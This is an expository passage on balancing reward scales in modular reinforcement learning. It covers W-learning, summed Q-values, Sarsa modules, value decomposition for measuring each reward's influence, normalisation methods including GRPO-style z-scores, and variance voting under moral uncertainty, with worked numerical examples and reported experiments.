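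Humphrys proves a more exact result for a module that receives r for a good event and s otherwise. Since its action gaps are proportional to r − s, its W-value is

Wᵢ(x) = C(r − s)

where C is the discounted amount of good events that the module misses when the agent overrules it. With the same good event and the same opponents, a module with rewards of (8, 5) is stronger than one with (2, 0), which is stronger than one with (10, 9), because the differences are 3, 2 and 1.

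The proportion holds only while the same module is winning. If a larger r − s makes a module the new winner, the other modules have to learn new W-values against it. Giving every module the same r − s does not make them equally strong, because C may differ between modules.

| Rule | Effect of shifting one module's rewards | Effect of multiplying one module's rewards | What needs normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
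| W=Q | Can change the action | Can change the action | Zero point and size of the Q-values |
| Sum | None | Can change the action | Size of the action gaps |
| W-learning | None | Can change the action | Size of the action gaps |

Even after normalisation, W=Q ignores how much a module's Q-values differ between actions. A module with a Q-value of 9 for every action still wins over one with a Q-value of 8 or 0, depending on the action. The sum's weakness is that it depends on how many modules share a goal. Adding an exact copy of a module doubles that module's action gaps in the sum, just as a multiplier of 2 would, but doesn't raise the highest Q-value or the largest loss.

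Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, measured how unequal reward sizes affect the sum. Their agent was a rabbit in a small grid, with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. The food module received 1 for eating and −0.1 otherwise, and the wolf module received −1 when the wolf caught the rabbit and 0.1 otherwise. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written that module, the agent settled at a clearly lower level on a separate score for the whole agent.

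Simpkins and Isbell also cite a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, who applied Arrow's theorem about voting systems to modules. With three or more actions, no rule can have all of the following properties:

- it works for any set of modules;
- it selects an action that every module prefers;
- its choice between two actions does not depend on which others are available;
- it ignores the scale of each module's Q-values;
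- it does not let one module decide everything.

The sum has every desired property except insensitivity to scale. A designer who uses it has to make the scales comparable another way, or let a learned arbitrator decide, as Simpkins and Isbell did.

### Modules that expect to be in control

Comparable scales are not enough if the Q-values are wrong. As in the fork example, each Q-learning module's values are calculated as if that module will choose every later action. Apart from learning errors, they are therefore never too low for the agent's actual behaviour, and they are too high wherever other modules will overrule that module in ways that reduce its return.

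A module overestimates the value of its current state by the expected value of L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …, where L₀ is the loss that W-learning measures at this step, L₁ the loss at the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a module that loses 0.5 at every step overestimates by 5. W-learning doesn't correct this, because each W-value is the loss from one step without control, assuming the module regains control immediately afterwards.

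The overestimates can even stop an agent from moving. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with three goals, each one step away in a different direction. Each goal has its own module and gives a reward of 1, once. Each module's Q-values are calculated as if the robot will go straight to that module's goal after the current action. If the robot stays for a step, every goal is still one step away, so with γ = 0.9 the Q-values for staying add up to 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If the robot moves to one goal, that module's Q-value is 1. The other two goals are then two steps away, back through the junction, so their modules' Q-values are 0.81 each, and the sum is 2.62. The robot therefore stays, and because the Q-values are the same at the next step, it keeps staying and never collects a reward.

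This happens for any γ between 0.5 and 1. W=Q and W-learning avoid it because staying is not the best action for any module. Humphrys's rule of choosing the action that minimises the largest loss to any module does not avoid it, because each module loses 0.1 if the agent stays, while two of them lose 0.19 if it moves. In his 1996 paper, Humphrys warned that trying to satisfy most modules could lead to dithering, in which the agent pursues no goal to its end.

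Sarsa, which Russell and Zimdars use to avoid such overestimates, makes the following update, where a′ is the action that the whole agent takes in the new state:

Qᵢ(x, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(x, a) + α [rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(y, a′)]

If the robot keeps staying at the junction, each module gets a reward of 0 followed by another stay, so its Q-value for staying shrinks towards zero and the robot soon moves. More generally, each Q-value comes to estimate the reward the module will get from the agent's actual behaviour, and the sum of the Q-values estimates the reward the whole agent will get. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent then reaches the best overall policy, provided the sum of the modules' rewards is what the designer cares about.

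Sprague and Ballard reached the same design independently in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (2003). Earlier methods found the best policy for each goal separately and then merged them, but Sprague and Ballard objected that policies learned in isolation may work badly together. Their modules instead learn while the agent pursues all the goals at once.

With Sarsa, a designer can no longer rescale a Q-function after training it. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compares three assumptions for training a module about how later actions will be chosen: by that module alone, from the combined Q-values, or at random. Assuming random actions keeps the modules independent, so a designer can still rescale them afterwards. But an agent acting at random near a cliff sometimes falls off, so these modules overestimate nearby dangers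 and can make the agent too cautious.

### One network compared with four

Dulberg and colleagues nevertheless got good results by summing the Q-values of ordinary Q-learning modules. Their agent moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It had to keep four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, near 5. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

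They compared one deep Q-network, trained on a single combined reward, with four smaller networks, each trained on the reward for one level. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total, and every network received the same full input. The discount factor γ was 0.5, which had worked best for the single network. This low value limits the overestimation problem because the modules give little weight to later steps. At the junction described above, staying and moving would have equal value for a robot with γ = 0.5.

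The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. Both agents began by acting at random and gradually stopped, and Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single network performed better with longer periods, but the modular agent did as well with 1 step as the best single networks did with any period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between modules takes the place of random exploration, since a module that isn't in control still learns from the results of actions chosen by the module that is.

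The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network's control of them got worse and did not clearly recover.

Reward sizes may partly explain this last result. A module's reward was the reduction in the square of its level's distance from 5. The single network's reward was the reduction in the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances, which is not the sum of the modules' rewards. Suppose every level is 1 away from its target and the agent brings one of them to within 0.9. The module for that level receives 0.19 and the single network receives about 0.088. If another level is stuck 15 away from its target, the module still receives 0.19, but the single network receives less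 than 0.001. The stuck level therefore made the single network's rewards for the other three more than 100 times smaller, and also gave the network an unfamiliar input.

The modular agent didn't need normalisation, because its four modules had the same reward formula, target, starting level and rate of decline. The formula also gave more weight to urgent needs. Raising a level by 0.1 gives a reward of 0.79 when the level is 4 below its target and 0.19 when it is 1 below, so the most depleted need tends to contribute the largest differences between actions to the summed Q-values.

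## Finding out which reward controls the agent

When an agent sums its modules' Q-values, control can pass from one module to another as the state changes. To find out whether a reward is too strong or too weak, a designer has to look at the states where the modules' Q-values are highest for different actions.

### When a module gets its way

Take two modules and two actions. In state x, module 1 prefers action a by an action gap of g₁(x), and module 2 prefers action b by a gap of g₂(x). If the designer multiplies the modules' Q-values by m₁ and m₂, the sum favours action a when

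m₁g₁(x) > m₂g₂(x)

Only the ratio of the multipliers matters, so multiplying both by 10 changes nothing. A state is contested if the modules prefer different actions there. Module 1 wins a contested state if m₁/m₂ is above g₂(x)/g₁(x), a threshold that usually differs from state to state. If m₁/m₂ is above the highest threshold, module 1 wins every contested state and so dominates the agent.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an animal has a safety module that gives fleeing the highest value and a food module that gives eating the highest value. Near a wolf, the safety gap is 0.8 and the food gap is 0.5. Far from the wolf, the safety gap falls to 0.1 and the food gap stays at 0.5.

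| Multipliers | Near the wolf (safety gap, food gap) | Far from the wolf (safety gap, food gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.8, 0.5: flees | 0.1, 0.5: eats |
| Safety 10, food 1 | 8, 0.5: flees | 1, 0.5: flees |
| Safety 1, food 10 | 0.8, 5: eats | 0.1, 5: eats |

With the original reward sizes, the animal flees when the wolf is near and eats when the wolf is far away. Multiplying the safety reward by 10 makes the animal flee even from a distant wolf, and multiplying the food reward by 10 makes it ignore a wolf beside it. The animal behaves sensibly as long as the safety multiplier is between 0.625 (0.5/0.8) and 5 (0.5/0.1) times the food multiplier.

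### What makes an action gap large

A module's average reward is a poor guide to how much it controls the agent. Suppose the safety module receives −1 when the wolf catches the animal and 0 otherwise. If the animal avoids the wolf, the module's average reward is close to 0, even though the module determines what the animal does whenever the wolf is near. Conversely, a robot might receive a reward of 1 on every step when its battery isn't empty. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values for this reward are close to 10, but while the battery is full they are almost the same for every action, so the reward has little effect on the robot's choices.

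A module's gap depends on how much the module would lose if the agent took the other action. The table below uses γ = 0.9 and starts with a module that can get a single reward of 1 with its next action. The other module's action delays that reward by two steps, one to move away and one to come back.

| Situation | Value of own action | Value of other module's action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward of 1, available now | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
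| Larger: reward of 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| More frequent: reward of 1 at every step from then on | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Later: reward comes with the tenth action | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Unrecoverable: other action loses the reward for good | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two modules with the same maximum reward can therefore have very different gaps. A module for avoiding death may have a large gap because the agent cannot undo the mistake, while a food module may have a small one because a mistake only delays the food a little. The gap also depends on the discount factor. Raising γ to 0.99 shrinks the gap in the first row from 0.19 to about 0.02, because a short delay then lowers the Q-value less. In the third row, it raises the two Q-values to 100 and 98.01, but the gap only grows from 1.9 to 1.99, so large Q-values do not imply large gaps.

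The house robot had similar patterns. *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, a chapter of Humphrys's thesis, lists the states in which the modules had their highest W-values. They included states where the robot had identified a human as a stranger, because one module could then collect a reward at every step by keeping the stranger in sight. The fire module had higher W-values when it could see the fire directly than when a wall was in the way, because the wall made several directions reasonable and the module therefore lost less when another module chose the action.

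Humphrys also describes how one large reward can control the robot. If the module for following walls had a much larger reward than the other modules, whose rewards were set at 0.001, it would win in almost every state. The robot would then stand still with a wall in sight, because the module's reward did not require movement. Letting one module dominate is a quick test of whether its reward function describes the intended goal.

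### Two experiments with a rabbit and a wolf

Reward sizes can upset the balance in either direction, as two studies of a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a predator show. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, which made the safety rewards too large and lowered the score of an agent that summed its modules' Q-values. Their rabbit lived in a 5 × 5 grid and could move north, south, east or west. Food reappeared elsewhere after the rabbit ate it, and the rabbit reappeared in a new place after the wolf caught it, so the task never ended.

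Simpkins and Isbell tested two agents, each with the original and the larger wolf rewards. One agent summed the Q-values of Sarsa modules. The other, Arbi-Q, used a learned arbitrator to choose which module to obey in each state. The discount factor was 0.9, and the probability of a random action during training started at 0.4 and fell steadily. They paused learning 100 times in each run, each time testing the agent in 1,000 episodes without random actions. Their overall score gave the agent 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

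Simpkins and Isbell give the results only as learning curves. The summed agent's score fell with the larger wolf rewards, but Arbi-Q's stayed similar to what the summed agent scored with the original rewards.

The sums of the original rewards happened to match the score exactly after rescaling. A step with food brought 1 from the food module and 0.1 from the wolf module, a step with a capture brought −0.1 and −1, and any other step brought −0.1 and 0.1. The sums are 1.1, −1.1 and 0. Dividing them by 2.2 and adding 0.5 gives the scores, 1, 0 and 0.5, so the summed agent was learning to maximise the score itself. After the multiplication, the sums were 2, −10.1 and 0.9. Compared with a step with neither event, a capture now lowered the summed reward ten times as much as a meal raised it, although the two still changed the score by equal amounts.

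Arbi-Q is robust because its arbitrator uses only each module's preferred action, which doesn't change when the designer multiplies the module's rewards. The arbitrator also learned from the score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both agents, whereas the summed agent learned only from the module rewards. The experiment is good evidence that badly scaled rewards harm a summed agent, but it tested only one multiplier in one small world.

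Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested more reward scales and used neural networks. They compared four agents:

- one that summed the Q-values of Q-learning modules;
- Arbi-Q;
- their own method, GRACIAS, in which an arbitrator learns how much weight to give each module in each state;
- a single deep Q-network trained on the overall reward.

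Besides the rabbit's world, they used Racetrack, a test task from Russell and Zimdars's work, and the Atari game Qbert. They trained each agent with five random seeds and measured its average overall reward per episode over 15 test runs. These results also appear only as curves.

In one comparison, Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose reward scales with which the summed agent had done badly, so its poor results there don't measure how often summing fails. In the rabbit's world, the food rewards were much larger than the predator rewards, and the rabbit tended to ignore the predator and die quickly. This is the opposite of the imbalance that Simpkins and Isbell created. With the chosen scales, GRACIAS learned a good policy in all three tasks. The single network reached similar results, but more slowly.

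They then trained the three modular agents on the rabbit task with five different reward scales. The summed agent was unstable and ended with a lower score at many of these scales. Arbi-Q's results hardly depended on the scale, but it learned slowly and never reached a good policy. GRACIAS did well even with highly skewed rewards.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for "comparable" reward scales, meaning those at which the summed agent reached about the same quality as the single network. With these scales, the summed agent learned faster than the single network on Racetrack and the rabbit task. It also learned slightly faster than GRACIAS at first, because it had no weights to learn. In Qbert, however, it failed to learn a good policy even after long training. Gupta and colleagues think a fixed scale doesn't work in this game because the importance of each module changes too much between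 states.

They attribute the success of a fixed scale in the rabbit's world to the predator module, which assigns equal value to all actions that don't lead to immediate death. The food module therefore needs only enough weight to break the tie. The action gap for safety is 0 when the predator is no immediate threat, so even a very large safety multiplier would not make the rabbit flee unnecessarily.

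That explanation requires the gap to be exactly 0. In Simpkins and Isbell's world, a step towards the wolf could raise the risk of a later capture, which would give the wolf module a small gap even when the wolf is far away. Neural networks also add errors. If a network wrongly values two equally safe actions 0.06 apart, a multiplier of 10 turns that error into a gap of 0.6, enough to override a food gap of 0.5.

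Arbi-Q matched the summed agent in Simpkins and Isbell's study but did worse in Gupta and colleagues'. In Gupta and colleagues' world, the predator follows the rabbit almost constantly. The rabbit can be killed if the food module has full control, and it never collects the food if the predator module stays in control. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the horizontal axes of Simpkins and Isbell's graphs have different scales, and that Arbi-Q needed far more training than the summed agent to reach its result.

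### Getting a separate Q-value for each reward

To find out which reward is in control, a designer needs separate Q-values for each one. A modular agent already has them, but an agent trained on a single combined reward does not. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), solve this by giving one network a separate output for each part of the reward. If the combined reward is a weighted sum of parts Rᵢ with weights wᵢ, then

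Q(x, a) = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(x, a)

Here Qᵢ is the discounted amount of reward i that the agent expects if it takes action a and then follows its actual policy, as in Sarsa. The equation holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

MacGlashan and colleagues added this decomposition to soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. A simple version performed worse than the original method across eight simulated tasks. An improved version slightly outperformed the original overall but trained more slowly. On one walking task, it ran 26 training steps per second, compared with 174 for the original.

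Separate values can also expose prediction errors, which a designer should look for before trusting the action gaps. In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, the predicted value of the landing reward stayed flat near the end of each episode while the actual value rose. The simulator waited for many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's observations did not change during the wait. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input for the time since the lander had stopped moving, and the correlation between predicted and actual values over the last 25 steps of successful landings rose from 0.52 to almost 1. They also found positive predictions for the crash penalty, which can never be above 0.

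### Logging, rescaling and removing rewards

With reliable Q-values, a designer can run the agent and log each step where the modules prefer different actions. For each such step, let a be the action with the highest sum and b the runner-up. The contribution of module i to the choice is

mᵢ[Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, b)]

With two modules and two actions, these contributions are the multiplied action gaps, positive for the winning module and negative for the losing one. With more modules, the log can show whether a reward was decisive or merely favoured the winning action. Suppose a cleaning robot heads for the dirt, and the dirt module contributes 0.6, a smoke module 0.1 and the charging module −0.5. Heading for the dirt beats the alternative by 0.2. Removing the dirt module would reverse the choice between these two actions, but removing the smoke module would still leave a lead of 0.1.

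The designer should look at the gaps in different kinds of states, not only at their average. In the wolf example, the safety gap is 0.8 near the wolf and 0.1 far away, and those two numbers set the limits for the multiplier.

A module that rarely wins may still be receiving its rewards. In the house robot, the module for returning to the plug had a tiny reward and no effect on behaviour, but another module drew the robot towards the middle of the room, which took it past the plug quite often. Similarly, the module for checking unidentified humans nearly always yielded to the module for watching strangers, which also approached unidentified humans. Humphrys could see this because the checking module's W-values were low while the watching module was in control. A designer who counted only wins might have increased a reward that the module was already receiving.

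The designer can also change one multiplier, keep the others fixed, and watch the behaviour. For the animal, the designer might try safety multipliers of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and count meals and captures at each setting. With the gaps in the example, behaviour would change only between 0.5 and 1 and between 4 and 8. If it changed at every setting, the contested states would have many different thresholds, and the choice of multiplier would need more care. Humphrys expected a similar progression when raising a neglected module's reward by hand. The module would first win the one or two states most important to it, then more, until it dominated the robot.

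The number of meals or an overall score is a better measure here than the sum of the modules' rewards, because that sum changes when the designer multiplies one of the rewards, even if the agent behaves as before.

An agent that uses value decomposition, like one with Sarsa modules, must learn again before the designer can see the full effect of a new multiplier. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the separate values describe only the policy the agent has already learned. The designer can apply new weights to those values immediately, but the results do not predict what the agent will do after further training.

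The most extreme test is to remove a reward. The designer can set its multiplier to 0, keep the other Q-values fixed, and find the proportion of states where the chosen action changes. This measures the reward's immediate control over the agent. Training a new agent without the reward measures its total effect, including its effect on what the agent explores and learns.

### Measuring influence with continuous actions

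An agent with continuous actions has no fixed list of alternatives to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore begin with the distance between the best action and the action that would be best if the agent had learned without reward i. Training a new agent without each reward would be expensive, so they approximate this distance using the slope of the Q-values. If ā is the agent's chosen action and Q₋ᵢ is the total without reward i, the influence of reward i is proportional to

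‖∇Q(x, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(x, ā)‖

Here ∇ is the slope, or how quickly the Q-value changes with the action. Because the two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the expression equals |wᵢ| times the steepness of Qᵢ at the chosen action. This is the continuous-action version of a multiplier times an action gap. A reward whose Q-value is large but nearly the same for every action has little influence. Dividing each influence by the sum of all the influences gives a fractional influence, which lets the designer compare the rewards in one state or over a whole training run.

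The approximation can hide a large difference in how much each reward affects the action. Suppose an agent chooses one number u, with Q-values of −10u² for one reward and −(u − 1)² for another. The first Q-value is highest at u = 0, the second at u = 1, and their sum at about u = 0.09. Removing the first reward would move the best action by 0.91, while removing the second would move it by 0.09. But at the combined best action, the two slopes are equal and opposite, so each reward has a fractional influence of 50%. When possible, a designer should also remove each reward in turn and recalculate the best action.

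In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged the fractional influence over ten training runs. The crash penalty's influence was high at first and then declined, which suggests that the agent first learned not to crash. The reward for landing had almost no effect early in training. The rewards for position, angle and speed, which exist only to guide learning, kept a large influence throughout. MacGlashan and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent might rely too much on them. Several other rewards never had much influence and may have been unnecessary.

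The measure also helped identify a problem in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. The robot gets a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. In one run of a trained agent, the penalty had more influence than the forward reward at only two points, first when the robot was about to fall into a pit and again when it could no longer advance and stood still to avoid falling.

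Early in training, the penalty generally had more influence than the forward reward. The predicted value of moving forward was close to 0, and in many episodes the robot did not move. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, because a robot that moves at random is much more likely to fall than to walk.

They tested this by starting the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raising it to 1 during training, which gave the forward reward more influence early on. Over the first 200,000 training updates, these robots made more forward progress than robots trained with a constant penalty.

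## Choosing how to normalise the rewards

Once a designer knows that one reward is too strong or too weak, the simplest correction is to normalise the size of each module's rewards or Q-values. If Sᵢ is the measure of size for module i, an agent that sums the normalised Q-values takes the action with the largest value of

Σᵢ Qᵢ(x, a)/Sᵢ

This is a weighted sum with weights of 1/Sᵢ. The formula for Sᵢ therefore determines how much of one reward the agent will give up for another, even if the designer never writes down a weight.

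### Five measures of size

In the table below, r̄ᵢ is module i's average reward per step, k is the number of actions, and μᵢ(x) is the average of the module's Q-values in state x.

| Measure | Formula for Sᵢ | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward range | max rᵢ − min rᵢ | Highest and lowest possible rewards |
| Standard deviation of rewards | √[mean of (rᵢ − r̄ᵢ)²] | Rewards from a record of the agent's steps |
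| Average return | mean of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is r̄ᵢ/(1 − γ) in a task that never ends | The same record, and a meaningful zero point |
| Spread of Q-values within a state | σᵢ(x) = √[(1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(x, a) − μᵢ(x))²] | Q-values of every action in the current state |
| Spread of Q-values across states | σᵢ = √[mean of σᵢ(x)² over visited states] | Q-values, and a record of the states visited |

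Only the average return depends on the zero point. Suppose a fire module receives 1 for putting out a fire, which happens on 1% of steps, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is 0.01. If the rewards were 2 and 1 instead, the average would be 1.01, and dividing by it would make the module about 100 times weaker than dividing the original rewards by 0.01, although its preferences are the same. A designer who uses averages should first set the lowest reward to 0, if the task allows it. A module that receives only penalties has a negative average, and dividing by that would reverse its preferences.

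When calculating the spread across states, it matters whether the spread within each state is calculated first. Suppose a module values two actions at 10 and 9 in one state and at 1 and 0 in another. The spread within each state is 0.5, so the spread across states is also 0.5. The standard deviation of all four values together is about 4.5, mostly because one state is better than the other whichever action the agent takes. Dividing by 4.5 instead of 0.5 would make the module nine times weaker for a reason unrelated to its choice of action.

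### One fire against several pickups

A robot might have a dirt module and a fire module, each of which receives a reward of 1 for its own event and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot collects dirt on 50% of steps and puts out a fire on 1%. A reward of 1 that arrives with probability p, and is otherwise 0, has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)], which is 0.5 for dirt and about 0.0995 for fire.

Now let the robot choose between putting out one fire and collecting dirt several times, ignoring delay.

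| Divide by | Dirt | Fire | Pickups that one fire is worth | One fire or three pickups? | One fire or ten pickups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward range | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pickups | Pickups |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.0995 | About 5 | Fire | Pickups |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | Fire | Fire |

Dividing by the average return gives the same result as dividing by the average reward if both modules have the same discount factor.

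Normalising by the range makes putting out one fire count as much as one pickup. Normalising by the standard deviation makes the two rewards vary equally from step to step. Normalising by the average makes the two goals contribute the same total over time, so a 10% drop in fires put out matters as much as a 10% drop in pickups.

None of these normalisations depends on how much damage a fire does. If fires became ten times rarer, one fire would be worth about 16 pickups when normalising by standard deviation and 500 when normalising by average, though each fire would be as dangerous as before. We also can't tell from the record whether the robot puts out few fires because few break out or because it is bad at putting them out.

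The standard deviation depends on the length of a time step. If the designer divides each step into ten shorter ones, without changing how often events happen per minute, the robot collects dirt on 5% of steps and puts out a fire on 0.1%. One fire is then worth about 7 pickups instead of 5.

A different weakness of the range is that it depends only on the two most extreme rewards. An action that gives a reward of 10 with a probability of 10% has the same expected reward, and so the same Q-value, as one that always gives 1, but its range is ten times larger.

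The spread of Q-values is closer to what determines the agent's choices. Suppose the robot has two actions, and the wrong one lowers the dirt module's Q-value by one pickup in 50% of states and the fire module's by one fire in 1%. The spread within a state is half the gap between the two actions' Q-values. The root-mean-square spread across states is 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35, for dirt and 0.5 × √0.01, or 0.05, for fire. Dividing by these spreads makes one fire worth about 7 pickups, so it outweighs three pickups but not ten.

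If the designer instead divides by the spread within the current state, the modules tie in both cases. The dirt module's gap is 3 or 10 and the fire module's gap is 1, but dividing each gap by half of itself gives 2.

### Objections to scaling within a state

Humphrys considered a weight of this kind for W-learning. A module would compete with the z-score of its preferred action, which is the number of standard deviations by which the action's Q-value exceeds the module's average in that state:

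Wᵢ(x) = [Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − μᵢ(x)]/σᵢ(x)

With two actions, the average lies halfway between the Q-values, and the higher Q-value is exactly one standard deviation above it. The weight is therefore 1 whenever the Q-values differ. A module with Q-values of 4.1 and 4 gets the same weight as one with Q-values of 10 and 0.

In the wolf example, the animal's safety gap was 0.8 near the wolf and 0.1 far away, and its food gap was 0.5 in both places. Scaling within each state turns all of these gaps into 2. The same module then wins in both places, whatever multipliers the designer applies afterwards, so the animal either flees from distant wolves or eats beside a near one.

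With more actions, the z-score can differ from 1, but it still doesn't measure the stakes. If one of nine actions is worth 1 and the others 0, the best action's z-score is about 2.8. If eight are worth 1 and one is worth 0, it is about 0.35. Both z-scores stay the same if the 1s become 1,000s.

Recent methods for training language models also scale rewards within a single situation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to one prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and converts the totals into z-scores. The model learns to produce answers with high scores. The answers to a prompt correspond to the actions in a state.

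Because GRPO adds the rewards before scaling them, the most variable reward has the most influence. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that when the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the final score is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. To correct this, they compute a z-score for each reward separately and add the z-scores, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

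They tested this on translation from English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A small Llama model trained with GRPO to translate into Japanese raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it stopped using Japanese characters, because text without difficult Japanese words counts as readable. A second language model, used as a judge, preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With separate z-scores, readability was 0.69, accuracy was 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time. Separate z-scores also had the highest preference rate in the other four combinations of model and language.

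This is good evidence against adding raw rewards when one varies much more than the others. It is weaker evidence for giving rewards equal influence in general, because a useful translation has to be both accurate and readable.

*GDPO* (2026) also scales each reward separately, because scaling the total can erase differences between groups of answers. Two answers with totals of 0 and 1 get z-scores of −1 and 1, and so do two answers with totals of 0 and 2. Separate scaling can preserve this difference if the 2 comes from two different rewards. But with two answers, each reward still becomes −1 and 1 whether the answers differ slightly or enormously, which is the problem Humphrys described.

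Scaling by the range within a group has a similar effect. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommended items, gives the worst list on each objective a score of about 0 and the best a score of about 1. An objective on which the lists are nearly equal can therefore have as much influence as one on which they differ greatly, though an objective on which they are exactly equal has none.

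Humphrys also objected that scaling removes the designer's means of making a goal stronger. If the designer multiplies a module's Q-values by c, both the loss that W-learning measures and the standard deviation grow by a factor of c, so the scaled weight stays the same. Some modules still have larger scaled losses than others, so they remain unequal in strength, but the designer can no longer adjust the inequalities. Humphrys wanted unequal modules, and since the designer has to adjust their rewards anyway, he saw no need for scaling first.

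*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* avoids separate scaling for a similar reason. It divides all the reward components by one common number, so that their sum has a variance of 1 and their ratios stay as the designer set them. This keeps training stable but does not correct a component that is too large relative to the others.

The designer can also regain control by applying a multiplier after the scaling. *PackFlow* (2026), which trains a model to predict the structure of molecular crystals, converts an energy reward and a force reward to z-scores and mixes them with weights of λ and 1 − λ. The designer can choose λ without knowing the original units. However, a multiplier that is the same in every state can't restore the differences in stakes that scaling within each state has removed.

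### The case for equalising variance

Moral philosophers have a similar problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right. One theory may measure the wrongness of an action by the number of people it harms and another by the rules it breaks, so they have no common unit. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose that theories a person is equally confident in should have "equal say" over that person's decisions. They conclude that the best way to do this is to give every theory the same variance across the available options.

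One argument against normalising by the range uses the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that forbids all lies. Under the utilitarian theory, the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. The absolutist theory treats nearly every action as either permissible or absolutely wrong. If both theories have the same range, a single lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family.

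If a robot's dirt module receives a reward of 1 for dirt and 1,000 for finding a lost ring, dividing by the range reduces the reward for ordinary dirt to 0.001. The ring would affect the standard deviation less than the range if the robot rarely found rings.

The first argument for variance measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that values all options equally, since such a theory has no influence. Ordinary geometric distance is proportional to the standard deviation. But if distance is the sum of the absolute differences across options, it is proportional to the average distance from the median, and if it is the largest single difference, it is half the range. The argument therefore supports variance only if one already accepts the ordinary measure of distance.

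The second argument is based on how much a theory gains from a small increase in the confidence placed in it. The chance that the increase will reverse a choice between two options is proportional to the difference in value that the theory assigns to them. The benefit of the reversal, by the theory's own measure, is that same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference, and averaging this over pairs of options gives a quantity proportional to the variance. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, the average absolute difference is the right measure instead. The squared difference is more natural for a learning agent, because the amount of reward at stake matters as well as the number of choices each reward function decides.

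Like Humphrys, MacAskill and colleagues reject scaling within a single decision, partly because it prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others. They also show that it can lead to choices that go in a circle. The example below uses their numbers for three modules with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 (weight 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
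| Module 2 (weight 0.3) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Module 3 (weight 0.3) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two actions are available, scaling within the decision sets each module's preferred action to 1 and the other to 0. The agent then chooses B over A with a weight of 0.7, C over B with 0.7, and A over C with 0.6. With one fixed scale for all decisions, A, B and C have weighted sums of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the agent always ranks C above B and B above A.

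Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied the idea to learning agents. In their variance voting, each theory has its own reward function and Q-function, and the agent takes the action with the largest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(x, a) − μᵢ(x)]/σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence, or degree of belief, in theory i, and σᵢ is the spread of its Q-values across states. Subtracting μᵢ(x) doesn't affect the agent's choice of action. The designer multiplies by the credence after scaling, and so keeps the control that Humphrys wanted.

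They tested the method in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people and the agent can divert it towards one person. The utilitarian reward was minus the number of people harmed. The deontological reward penalised only harm that the agent actively caused. Increasing this penalty from 1 to 10 changed the decisions of an agent that summed the raw rewards, but not those of an agent that used variance voting. The variance-voting agent also became more willing to divert the trolley as X increased.

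Scaling across states can also solve the animal's problem. If the animal spends half its time near the wolf, the spread of its safety values is √[(0.4² + 0.05²)/2], or about 0.29, and the spread of its food values is 0.25. Dividing by these spreads gives a safety gap of about 2.8 near the wolf and 0.35 far away, and a food gap of 2 in both places, so the animal flees when the wolf is near and eats when the wolf is far away.

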